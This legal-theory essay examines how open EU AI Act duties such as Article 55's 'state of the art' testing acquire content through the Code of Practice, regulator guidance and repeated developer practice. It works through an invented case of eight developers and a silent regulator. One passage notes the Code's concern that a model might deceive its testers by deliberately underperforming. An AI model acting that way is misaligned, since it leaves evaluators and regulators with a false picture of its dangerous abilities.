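# How vague AI safety duties get their meaning from regulator and developer practice

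## What is an indeterminate safety standard, and when is it settled?

An indeterminate safety standard is a legal duty whose wording leaves unclear what it requires in a large share of real cases. Laws on advanced AI in the European Union and several American states rely heavily on such duties. They require companies that train AI models to follow the "state of the art", control "systemic risk" or act "reasonably", and leave regulators, courts and the companies to work out the details later.

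The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main example. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act calls a developer that places such a model on the European market a "provider". Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models of the day, which could cause large-scale harm.

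### The words of Article 55

Article 55(1), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, sets out those heavier duties. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Finally, it must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This last duty appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

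Suppose a developer has finished training a model, wants to release it in five weeks, and needs to know how much testing is enough. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, tests or testers. Under *Recital 114* (DATUREX), one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the Act's articles, providers should perform "the necessary model evaluations", in particular before the model first goes on the market. So some of the testing has to come before release, but the amount is defined circularly, as whatever is necessary.

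The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to setting a number. The code is voluntary, and providers may follow it to show compliance with the Act. An appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for evaluation teams "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". In the month the chapter was released, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

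Five weeks is 25 business days, which is more than 20, but the 20 days are an example and cover only "most" risks. They also come with further conditions that are themselves open to interpretation: "adequate" computing budgets, "adequate" staffing, and testers at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it. The chapter also opens with a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The length of testing alone, whether ten days or thirty, therefore does not clearly show whether a developer has obeyed the law.

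### Rules, standards and what each costs

Lawyers call a command like "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" a rule and one like "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis that is the usual starting point for choosing between them, distinguishes them by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right conduct in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the people who must guess their meaning before acting and for the adjudicator who later judges those people's conduct.

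Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard therefore depends on how often it will be applied, because writing is a one-time cost and each application adds another. Let W be the extra cost of writing the rule, and A the extra cost of each application of the standard. The rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds W/A. With invented figures, if the rule costs 100 units more to write and the standard costs 5 units more per use, the two break even at 20 uses. If the technology changes so fast that the rule is useless after ten, the savings never cover the extra cost of writing it, and the drafters have to start again.

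Part of the case for open wording in Article 55 is that few companies are affected and their models change from one year to the next. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says its safety chapter concerns only a "small number of providers". But each application of "state of the art" can require a testing campaign and extensive legal advice, and can delay a launch, so a precise rule might pay for itself sooner than the number of companies suggests.

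Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its meaning is settled, and the Code illustrates why. Its safety chapter runs to about forty pages and is far more detailed than Article 55. Some of it consists of plain rules. For example, a signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, unredacted access to its safety framework (its own written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks) within five business days of confirming it. But much of the rest, though detailed, depends on words like "appropriate", whose meaning still has to be settled later.

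### Why the words are open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every general rule is indeterminate in some cases, which he called "open texture". A rule against taking vehicles into a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the doubt to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided in advance how much quiet in the park they would give up to let children play.

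Open texture is a matter of degree. Most things that arrive at the park gate are obviously vehicles or obviously not, and only a few are hard to classify. It is usually hard, however, to decide whether the testing of a new AI model is "state of the art". Hart wrote that in some fields cases vary so much and so unpredictably that a legislature does better to set a very general standard, such as a safe system of work, and let a specialised body make the detailed rules.

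Three different things can make a legal word open, and they call for different repairs:

- **Ambiguity** means that a word has two or more distinct meanings. "State of the art" can refer to what competent firms ordinarily do or to the most advanced thing anyone can do. Somebody has to pick, and the Code picks the forefront, beyond what it calls best practice.
- **Vagueness** means that a word has one meaning without a sharp edge. Everyone knows what "adequate" cybersecurity is about, and no dictionary will reveal where inadequate begins. Somebody has to draw a line.
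- **Deliberate delegation** means that the legislature knew the answer was missing and gave someone else the job of supplying it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, for instance, providers must publish a summary of their training content according to a template from the AI Office. The repair is for the AI Office to write the template.

Article 55 mixes all of these. Its delegation is also odd, because Article 56 leaves the measures for assessing and managing systemic risk to codes of practice, which are not binding in themselves.

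Explaining one vague term by another does not help much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers some systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider unsure what "adequate" means in Article 55 could borrow this explanation, though it belongs to a different duty, and would then need to know what the state of the art is.

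Legislators have reasons to accept this vagueness. A number fixed in 2024 would reflect what people knew then. By July 2025 the Code already called for techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming, and a statutory number of test days would not have addressed that risk. Developers also know far more than legislators about what a given test costs and what it detects. An open duty lets developers make the first decision about what it requires, although they also save money by reading it narrowly.

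The openness also burdens companies, as the Digital Omnibus officially acknowledges for a separate part of the Act, on "high-risk" AI systems in uses such as recruitment. Technical standards were supposed to spell out that part's general requirements, but they arrived late. According to the recitals, the delay made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs significantly. The legislature gave this as its reason for postponing the duties. It gave no figures, so the recitals are weak evidence of how large the costs were, but they are better evidence that lawmakers regard an open duty without supporting detail as a real problem.

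Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and Council rejected that mechanism and set fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement therefore took the form of a rule, with dates that are easy to write and apply. The amendment did not postpone Article 55 or change its wording.

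### Three tests of settlement

People call a standard "settled" when any of three things is true, and the three come apart easily.

A settled safety standard has three features. First, developers with similar models have come to do similar things. Second, developers and the regulator believe the law requires that conduct, so both expect a developer who departs from it to have to justify doing so. The third is closure, which means that somebody with authority has decided what the standard requires and the next dispute starts from that decision.

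In the testing example, suppose every developer tests for four weeks because that is how long the usual release schedule allows. Their conduct has converged, but nobody thinks the Act requires four weeks. When competition tightens, developers cut testing to two weeks, and no one has a legal complaint.

Providers can also agree that the law requires something but differ in how they do it. Article 55 explicitly mentions adversarial testing, so every provider under the duty has reason to accept that it must do some. One provider could spend three days on it and another six weeks, each sincerely believing that it had complied.

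Closure can also come before developers change their practice. If the AI Office found the Code inadequate, Article 56(9) would let the Commission set common rules for carrying out the duties. A rule requiring thirty days of testing would close the question on the day it took effect, before any developer had changed its schedule. If developers then ignored the rule, the question would be closed only formally.

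A standard is hardest to classify when developers follow the same practice and agree with the regulator that it is required, but no decision or judgment has confirmed it. For example, all developers might test for 20 business days, and both they and the AI Office might think the Act requires this. For everyday purposes, the 20-day period would work as well as a rule until a developer with a late product or a new official with different views questioned it. Legal theorists disagree about whether a practice that everyone has accepted for long enough can settle a question by itself.

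A standard is fully settled when those under the duty and those who enforce it expect the same conduct, treat it as required, and have stopped reopening the question in each case. Signatures on the Code are only a start. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. A company that signs makes a promise about its future conduct, but because the Code is voluntary, it can still believe that the Act requires less.

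### From statute to court ruling

Several kinds of instrument can give Article 55 its content, and they differ in who makes them and in how much force they have.

| Instrument | Who acts | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | European Parliament and Council | Yes, everyone within its scope |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft, the Commission and a board of member states assess, providers choose whether to sign | No; following it helps a provider demonstrate compliance |
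| Harmonised standard | European standardisation organisations | Its use is voluntary, but compliance with it brings a presumption of conformity |
| Guidance | The Commission | No, though it shows how the Commission reads the Act |
| Enforcement decision | The Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, the company it addresses, subject to review in court |
| Court ruling | Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes, and its reading of the Act governs later cases |

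The "presumption of conformity" in the third row means that a company that meets the standard counts as meeting the duty, as far as the standard covers it, unless someone shows otherwise. Codes of practice do not create this presumption. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus say so expressly and describe the codes as having "limited legal effect". A provider may rely on a code until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, as xAI must for copyright and transparency.

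Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity within the Union", which might have strengthened the Code. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the ground that a document with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. The Commission can still write common rules, but only if the Code is found inadequate, and the Commission and the board have found it adequate.

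So far, guidance has most clarified who falls under the duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, for example, that a company that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Code also has a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where signatories meet to keep their application of the Code coherent.

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, so no national regulator can produce a competing reading of Article 55 by fining a provider under it. The Court of Justice can rule on the article's meaning only if a provider challenges a decision or a national court refers a question. In early December 2026, the Commission was still planning its first formal proceedings on these duties.

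## How can repeated practice decide what a law requires?

Until the Commission issues a decision or a court gives a judgment, Article 55 can get its detailed meaning only from what developers and the AI Office do. Lawyers have argued for centuries about when repeated conduct becomes law, mostly the conduct of states, presidents and merchants. The Court of Justice has no duty to apply their theories to the AI Act. The theories still matter because people who say that a standard has "settled in practice" are usually relying on one of them, and they disagree about what makes a common practice legally required.

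### Eight developers and a silent regulator

Suppose a law worded like Article 55 covers eight developers. For three years, each spends the four weeks before every release checking whether its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. All eight run the same test and describe it in their filings to the regulator, which never objects.

Then two disputes break out. One developer, late with a product, tests for only a week, and the regulator accuses it of breaking the law. Another tests for the usual four weeks, and the regulator says that is not enough.

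To win against the hurried developer, the regulator has to show that the practice created a duty to test for four weeks, while the other developer has to show that the practice gave it a right to stop at four weeks. The regulator's silence mainly supports the right to stop. An official who read three years of filings without complaint may well have thought the testing adequate. But nobody had run a one-week test, so the silence doesn't show whether the official would have accepted one.

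| Theory | Whose acts count | What they must think | What an objection does | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary international law | States, sometimes international organisations | The law obliges or entitles them to act this way | Exempts an early, persistent objector; enough objectors stop the rule from forming | General practice that states accept as law |
| Subsequent practice under a treaty | The treaty's parties | The treaty means this | Shows that the parties disagree | A reading the parties knowingly share |
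| Liquidation | Public officials outside the courts | They are answering the legal question | Keeps the question open | Dissenters give way and the public approves |
| Historical gloss | Branches of government | No deliberate reading of the text needed | Defeats a claim of acquiescence | Long practice without protest |
| Acceptance by officials | Judges and other officials | This is a common standard for all of us | Leaves the point open if officials split | Officials share the standard |
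| Mutual expectations | Everyone who deals with the others | Others will do this and count on me to do it | Joins the argument about what the practice is | Nothing final |
| Shared reading | The people who apply the rule together | The rule plainly means this | Reveals where agreement stops | Nothing final |

### Custom and treaties

International law has no legislature, so its lawyers have had to work out in detail how conduct can become law. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) reproduces the standard statement, which consists of 16 conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law. Under these conclusions, a customary rule exists where states follow a general practice and accept it as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and the Commission requires separate evidence of it.

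The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) uses red carpets to show that repeated practice alone does not create a legal duty. Governments regularly roll them out for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks international law requires it.

The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, though not perfectly uniform, and the states most involved in the activity need to take part. There is no minimum duration. A practice that all eight developers followed for three years would easily meet these requirements.

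Acceptance is the harder part. States must act from "a sense of legal right or obligation", so conduct that springs only from convenience or politics does not count. A test that developers run only because it fits their usual release schedule would not count either. The Commission says a practice is more likely to reflect a belief about the law if it burdens a state heavily or goes against its clear interests. Holding back a valuable model for a month is expensive, but a developer might do it just to avoid a scandal, so the expense doesn't prove that the developer believes the law requires the delay.

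A state can escape an emerging rule by becoming a "persistent objector". It must object clearly before the rule has formed, make the objection known to other states, and maintain it. A company cannot opt out of a statute this way. But if one of the eight had written to the regulator in the first year to say that it ran the test voluntarily and didn't think the law required it, the letter would be strong evidence against acceptance in so small a group. The Commission recognises customs that bind as few as two states, but only if every state concerned has accepted the practice as law.

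Taken literally, the doctrine gives the developers no part in making the rule. The Commission says that companies' conduct neither creates nor expresses customary law and matters only to the extent that states endorse or react to it. Even if developers counted as states, the regulator would lose to the developer that took less than four weeks, because there is no evidence that anyone thought four weeks was required. The developer that completed its four weeks has a better case, if the regulator's silence counts as acceptance.

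Treaty law is a closer parallel to Article 55 because it starts from an existing text. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider later practice "which establishes the agreement of the parties" on the treaty's meaning. Under the conclusions in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), such an agreement requires a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. If only some parties follow a practice, an interpreter may still use it, but as a supplementary aid. Practice carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated.

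Two limits apply to the eight developers. First, parties who merely adopt a practical arrangement take no position on what the text means. If the regulator accepted four weeks because it had no staff to examine anything longer, its acceptance did not change the meaning of the law. Second, practice can narrow or widen the range of possible readings, but states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice. Eight developers could not abolish Article 55's duty of adversarial testing by all skipping the tests for three years.

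It is also unclear who the "parties" to a statute are. For the AI Act, the natural answer is the European Parliament and the Council, which made it. The developers and the AI Office would then not be parties, and their three years of practice would be at most indirect evidence. A looser analogy would treat the regulator and the eight developers as the parties. The developer that tested for four weeks would then have a respectable argument that "state of the art" included its test. The analogy would help the regulator little against the hurried developer, because nobody had agreed that less testing was unlawful.

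### Liquidation and gloss

American constitutional lawyers face a similar problem, because the Constitution is short and old and officials have to act under it every day. *Constitution by Convention* quotes a letter in which James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, wrote that a "regular course of practice" might be needed to "liquidate & settle" the meaning of some of its terms. Madison used "liquidate" to mean "make clear".

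In 2019 the law professor William Baude turned the remark into a theory. According to *Madison's Waiver*, a critical response, the theory holds that officials outside the courts can settle an indeterminate text through a "course of deliberate practice". The text must be unclear to begin with, because practice may explain the Constitution but not alter it. Officials must then decide the question repeatedly and give constitutional reasons. Finally, the losing side must stop resisting and the public must approve, at least by implication.

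Madison's own career is the best example. As a congressman in 1791 he opposed a national bank as unconstitutional, and as president in 1816 he signed a law creating one. In an 1831 letter, reproduced by the online magazine Law & Liberty, he denied having been inconsistent. He explained that a course of "authoritative, deliberate, and continued decisions" was evidence of the public's judgment, and that he had yielded to it. Rakove, in *Madisonian Liquidation Unliquidated*, doubts that the idea interested Madison much. Baude, in *Liquidation, Then and Now*, replies that Madison's level of interest does not bind constitutional lawyers. That seems right, because the method has to stand on its merits.

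The eight developers' practice falls far short of liquidation. "State of the art" is unclear enough to qualify, but the developers are not public officials, and the regulator never decided anything or gave a reason. Nobody dissented, so there was no debate and no losing side, and the public could hardly have approved of filings it never saw.

The practice would come close to liquidation, and would settle both disputes, if the facts were quite different. Suppose the regulator publishes a reasoned opinion each year that the law requires four weeks and no more. A safety group argues for eight weeks and a developer for one, but both eventually drop their arguments. The legislature revisits the law without changing the relevant provision.

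"Historical gloss" requires less deliberation than liquidation but usually more time. *Practice and Precedent in Historical Gloss Games* describes how a gloss forms when one branch of government claims an authority and another acquiesces, meaning that it knows of the claim and could object but does not. Repetition strengthens the gloss, and nobody needs to have debated the text. Bradley and Siegel (2020) compare gloss with liquidation, which they treat as the rival account of how practice after the founding can count in interpreting the Constitution.

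The classic statement of how practice shapes law is Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. Frankfurter agreed that long-standing ways of governing can give meaning to a constitutional text, though they cannot replace it. He looked for a systematic, unbroken practice that Congress had known about and never questioned. In an earlier case, presidents had met that standard by withdrawing public land from sale 252 times over 80 years. Frankfurter found three seizures comparable to Truman's, all from 1941, and the Court ruled against Truman.

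If each of the eight developers released two models a year, there would be 48 tests in three years, many more than three instances but over a far shorter period than 80 years. Frankfurter set no threshold, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the practice qualifies as gloss. Gloss can support a right to stop at four weeks, since the developers openly treated four weeks as enough and the regulator let them. It gives the regulator little support against the hurried developer. The analogy is also strained, because Congress and the president share the work of government, while a developer and its regulator do not.

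### What officials treat as binding

Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who dominated English legal theory in the nineteenth century, defined law as the command of a sovereign, backed by threats. Schauer (2012), in *The Jurisprudence of Custom*, points out that customary law scarcely counts as law on this view. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* that a legal system rests instead on a practice in which officials, above all judges, use the same tests for what counts as law.

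Officials must not only behave alike but also take what Hart called the "internal point of view", which means they use the tests as a standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law as custom* contrasts this with mere habit. Postema (2012), in *Custom, Normative Practice, and the Law*, finds two further conditions in Hart. Each person must see the rule as a common, public standard and follow it partly because others do.

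Hart was explaining how a society identifies its law, so his theory doesn't directly determine how long a company must test a model. On his account, the developers' uniform conduct is just the behaviour of people subject to the law. But Schauer notes that after Hart, judges and other officials can adopt norms that arise among those people. It therefore matters whether officials have adopted the developers' practice.

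When every developer has taken four weeks for three years, it is hard to tell whether four weeks is a standard or only a habit. Officials show that they hold a standard mostly by how they treat people who break it, and until the hurried developer took one week, nobody had done less than four. Their response to that developer is therefore the first real evidence. If the regulator asks why the company fell short of four weeks, and the courts see that as the right question, four weeks has become a standard for them. If they ask only whether one week was good enough for this model, four weeks was only a habit.

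The hurried developer's defence can also show whether it accepts the norm. The International Law Commission cites the International Court of Justice's principle that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by pleading an exception. The developer concedes that four weeks is the norm if it says that its model was nearly identical to one it had already tested for that long, but it disputes the norm if it says that the law never required four weeks.

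### Mutual expectations and shared readings

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought all such theories focus too much on law made from above. *Human Interaction and the Law* (Fuller, 1969) uses the word "law" broadly enough to include the internal rules of unions, clubs and universities. In a later essay, *Law as an Instrument of Social Control* (Fuller, 1975), he quoted Hart's remark that custom is "not in the modern world a very important 'source' of law" and asserted the opposite. Fuller saw custom as a pattern of expectations that people form about one another through past dealings. For example, drivers in many societies passed oncoming vehicles on the right long before any statute required it.

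Fuller's best modern evidence was the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American business law. It recognises a "usage of trade", a practice regular enough that people can justifiably expect it to be followed in the next deal. It also recognises a "course of dealing", the past conduct between two parties that helps to interpret their present agreement. Fuller called a course of dealing a two-party customary law.

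Much depends on whether the eight developers were dealing with one another. Postema credits Fuller with the observation that custom is more than the kind of imitation seen when hikers follow a path someone else has blazed. Drivers need to know what other drivers will do, but a developer can test its own model without knowing how long its competitors test theirs. Eight developers copying a sensible test therefore look more like the hikers.

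However, each developer deals repeatedly with the regulator, so expectations could form between them. The developer plans its launches around four weeks of testing, and the regulator may plan its reviews around the same period. Fuller warned that courts that suddenly change how they read statutes can do serious injustice to people who relied on the old reading. By the same reasoning, a regulator that wants eight weeks should announce the change before it punishes anyone. The hurried developer may also have upset the regulator's plans, which gives the regulator the beginnings of an argument for a duty.

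Postema builds on Fuller and criticises the usual account of custom as regular behaviour plus a belief. His first objection is that any run of behaviour fits indefinitely many rules. The eight developers might have been following the rule "test for four weeks", but they might equally have been following "test for as long as your competitors do" or "test until a week passes without a new finding", if that always happened to take four weeks. All three rules fit the past three years of testing, but they may require different testing periods for the next model.

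Postema argues that adding beliefs does not solve the problem, because people who share a practice often disagree about its rule. They could not have a genuine dispute about what a custom requires if the rule existed only where their beliefs matched. He would look instead at how participants argue: what they claim, which failures they challenge and which excuses they accept. A custom becomes law in a legal system when it has a place in that system's network of reasons, and someone has to show this by argument.

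So Postema would want to read the correspondence. If developers defended their tests by citing Article 55, and the regulator's staff answered in the same terms, four weeks could already be part of what the law requires in practice. If the filings just list four weeks among other facts about the model, there is little to interpret. He also thinks an "instant custom" is possible, though the International Law Commission rules it out. English law supposedly once required a custom to date back to 1189, but Postema regards long duration mainly as a safeguard against passing fashions and wishful thinking. Three years might be long enough in a field where models change every few months, provided people had come to rely on the practice.

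Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, studies settings closer to that of the AI Office. Her 2002 article *Regulatory conversations* treats regulation as largely a process of communication. Her approach explains how a vague rule can be certain in practice if the people who use it read it the same way. "Adequate testing" may puzzle an outsider but have an obvious meaning for evaluators and officials who have discussed fifty models together. Even a long, detailed rule can be uncertain if its readers lack such a shared background. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2008) reports that supporters of regulating by broad principles value its flexibility, but firms would need a shared reading of the principles to use that flexibility without constantly guessing.

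In the invented case, the eight developers and the regulator may all be certain that the law requires four weeks. That certainty can break down when a ninth company arrives, a new head takes over the agency, or a judge reads the statute for the first time. The Code's Signatory Taskforce could develop a similar shared reading, but a provider that hasn't signed the Code would have no part in forming it.

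Black's account is better at predicting how people will behave than at deciding who is right. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) describes two ways to interpret a regulation. The "conversational" view treats it like understanding another speaker, so what the regulator and the firms took each other to mean matters a great deal. The "constructive" view draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that interpreters should read a practice in the way that best justifies it. A constructive interpreter would ask whether four weeks of testing actually reduces the risk of a biological attack. If the test misses the danger, agreement among nine insiders would not justify relying on it.

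### The circle in *opinio juris*

An old objection to custom as a source of law is that it seems to depend on a mistaken belief. In a 1969 judgment, the International Court of Justice required evidence that states believed a practice was "rendered obligatory by the existence of a rule of law requiring it". But the first states to follow a practice would be wrong to believe this, because the rule does not exist until enough states believe it does.

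Postema surveys several attempts to repair this problem. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, required only that participants believe they are following some norm, not necessarily a legal one. The international lawyer Brian Lepard replaces the belief that a rule exists with the belief that having one would be desirable. This avoids the circle, but a government can sincerely want a rule while thinking itself free until there is one. Postema looks at public argument instead of searching for a mental state.

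This circularity is less of a problem when a statute already exists. The law already requires the eight developers to evaluate their models, so they only have to judge how much evaluation it requires. The first developer to say "four weeks" is proposing an answer to an open question rather than reporting a rule that doesn't exist.

The International Law Commission warns that a state's compliance with a treaty, or with its own domestic law, does not by itself show that the state accepts a customary rule. Similarly, a signatory to the Code that tests for four weeks, the equivalent of the Code's 20 business days, may only be keeping its promise under the Code, so its conduct is little evidence of what it thinks the AI Act requires. For treaties, the Commission gives particular value to what non-parties do. By analogy, a developer that never signed the Code but tested for four weeks because it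 thought the Act required it would be better evidence than several signatories.

### Reading silence as consent

Silence can matter legally under most of these theories, and the invented case depends heavily on it. The International Law Commission accepts a state's failure to react as evidence only if the state knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and faced circumstances that called for a response. Inaction counts as a practice in itself only when it is deliberate.

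Hart imagined a sergeant who orders his soldiers to do extra chores and a general who learns of it and lets it continue. One could reasonably say that the general has tacitly ordered the chores. Hart doubted that the same could be said of a legislature that leaves a custom alone, because legislatures seldom pay attention to customs. A regulator that supervises eight companies is like the general, at least if its staff read the filings, but one with thousands of companies to supervise, or one with only three employees, is more like the legislature.

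Even a fully informed regulator may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the law, such as saving its staff for a worse offender or avoiding a fight it expects to lose. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, examine the same weakness in American government. Members of Congress often lack the motive to protest, although lawyers often treat a failure to protest as meaningful because they assume that Congress and the president will each defend their own powers. Bradley and Morrison still see a role for practice, but they want lawyers to explain why acquiescence matters in a given dispute and how they have identified it. Shalev Roisman, whose work *Madison's Waiver* cites, goes further and argues that acquiescence is too weak a foundation for constitutional meaning when it does not come mainly from constitutional analysis.

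Roisman's demand is probably too strict for testing standards. Companies have to plan, and a regulator that watches them plan for three years bears some responsibility for what they come to expect. That is a reason to give them fair warning before a change, but it doesn't show that the regulator has adopted four weeks as the correct reading of the law.

The people the test is supposed to protect have an even stronger complaint, since they said nothing because they did not know about the filings. The Commission will not count a state's confidential conduct as practice until other states learn of it, and the same ought to hold for confidential filings. The regulator's silence cannot show that the public agreed, whatever it shows about the regulator.

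Legal rules can also set in advance what silence will mean. Under the UN conclusions on treaties, nobody may presume that a state accepts an expert body's interpretation merely because the state stayed silent. A regulator could do the same by stating on every receipt that a failure to object is not approval. The regulator could then still demand more, and developers would lose much of the certainty that three years without an objection had given them.

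### Companies are not lawmakers

The last objection is that the eight developers lack the authority to set the standard. Nobody elected them, and they save money whenever it is low. Both sets of UN conclusions exclude private conduct from the practice that makes or authoritatively interprets international law. Sociologists who study how organisations shape the law that binds them have a similar worry about domestic regulation.

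Fuller's merchants suggest a partial reply. They were not lawmakers either, but their usages gained legal force in American courts because a statute allowed it. Postema makes the general point that each legal system determines the role of custom within it. A legislature that writes "state of the art" into a safety duty has arguably invited courts to look at what skilled developers do. It may have meant only that courts should consider this practice, without being bound by it. American judges in negligence cases, for instance, generally treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care but can still find the whole industry careless.

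The analogy with merchants fails because a bad practice harms different people in each case. A grain dealer sells one month and buys the next, so a usage that favors one side will eventually hurt the dealers who follow it. AI developers do not trade places with the people their models might harm. If eight developers settle on a test that is too short, most of the added risk falls on people who had no part in the practice and cannot bargain for a better one. Official endorsement therefore matters more for a safety standard than for a trade usage. A regulator that examined the four-week test, heard from people outside the industry and published its reasons would supply authority that the developers' agreement lacks. Judges in some legal systems also give extra weight to interpretations that an agency has held consistently.

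## How is "state of the art" getting its meaning under the EU AI Act?

Article 55 gives no method for deciding what counts as "state of the art". The Code's safety chapter at least defines the phrase (the full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). During 2026 the AI Office added detail through meetings, questionnaires and reports.

### Three levels of safety measure

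The chapter's glossary puts safety measures on three levels. The lowest is best practice, meaning what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. The second is the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". The highest is for innovations that go beyond the state of the art.

Suppose providers all agreed that the best check for biological danger was a written exam for the model, making that exam best practice. If university researchers had a better method, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help, that trial would be the state of the art, even if no provider had used it.

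This definition limits what the eight developers in the earlier invented case could achieve by agreeing. If all eight accepted their four-week test as the best available, it would be best practice, and the state of the art would lie beyond it. It makes more sense to read the duty as requiring more than the common method only where a better one exists. Read literally, it would put every provider in breach whenever nobody had invented anything better, which can't be what the drafters meant. Even on the more sensible reading, developers can't settle the meaning of "state of the art" just by all doing the same thing.

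The chapter also relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Whether this standard applies depends on the task, but where it does, a provider can meet it with a measure from any of the three levels.

| Task | Standard in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Writing the safety framework | State of the art |
| Evaluating the model and drawing out its hidden abilities | At least the state of the art |
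| Working out how harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad | At least the state of the art |
| Testing whether safeguards work | At least the state of the art |
| Choosing the safeguards | Appropriate |
| Protecting the model from theft | Appropriate to a security goal that the provider defines |
| Monitoring the model after release | Appropriate |

So a provider must use the best methods to find out how dangerous its model is, but has more discretion over what to do about the danger. Recital (a) of the chapter narrows that discretion, because in it signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A provider might use this exception for a small model that fails even an easy biology exam, but would struggle to use it for its most capable model, because a simple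 test is unlikely to show conclusively that such a model is harmless.

Under recital (f), a provider that demonstrates equal or better safety results with a more efficient method has advanced the state of the art, and that method deserves consideration for wider use. Developers therefore have a reason to work on more efficient tests as well as harder ones.

### What signatories write down

Under Measure 10.1, signatories record why they chose a particular measure, whether it was best practice, state of the art or something newer, so they can show the AI Office their reasons on request. A developer that runs only the written exam must therefore be able to explain why it left out the novice trial.

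The provider also sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The report describes how the provider ran and scored its evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider may redact it only where national security law requires redaction. Everyone else gets at most a summary, and the provider has to publish one only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

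The AI Office can therefore compare how all the signatories test, while the signatories see little of one another's methods. That is awkward because the definition of best practice depends on what providers accept among themselves. Public statements help a little. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start enforcing these duties, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such a statement shows other developers how OpenAI interprets the Code, which they could not learn from its conduct alone.

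Under recital (i), signatories have also agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance the AI Office gives on the AI Act, and in light of the chapter's purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. In effect, the AI Office can change what "state of the art" requires of signatories by publishing guidance, without amending the Code.

### Safe reference models

A developer that has already assessed one model can use that assessment to reduce the work of assessing another. Appendix 2 of the chapter calls the already assessed model a "safe reference model" and the other a "similarly safe or safer model". The comparison is specific to each risk, so a model can be a reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

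The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or its provider has put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office.
- The developer relying on it knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The appendix assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

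The second model must then be no more dangerous than the first. Its developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The second model must score no higher than the first on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, and these benchmarks must themselves be state of the art. The developer may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must not know of any other difference, for example in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk, and it must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

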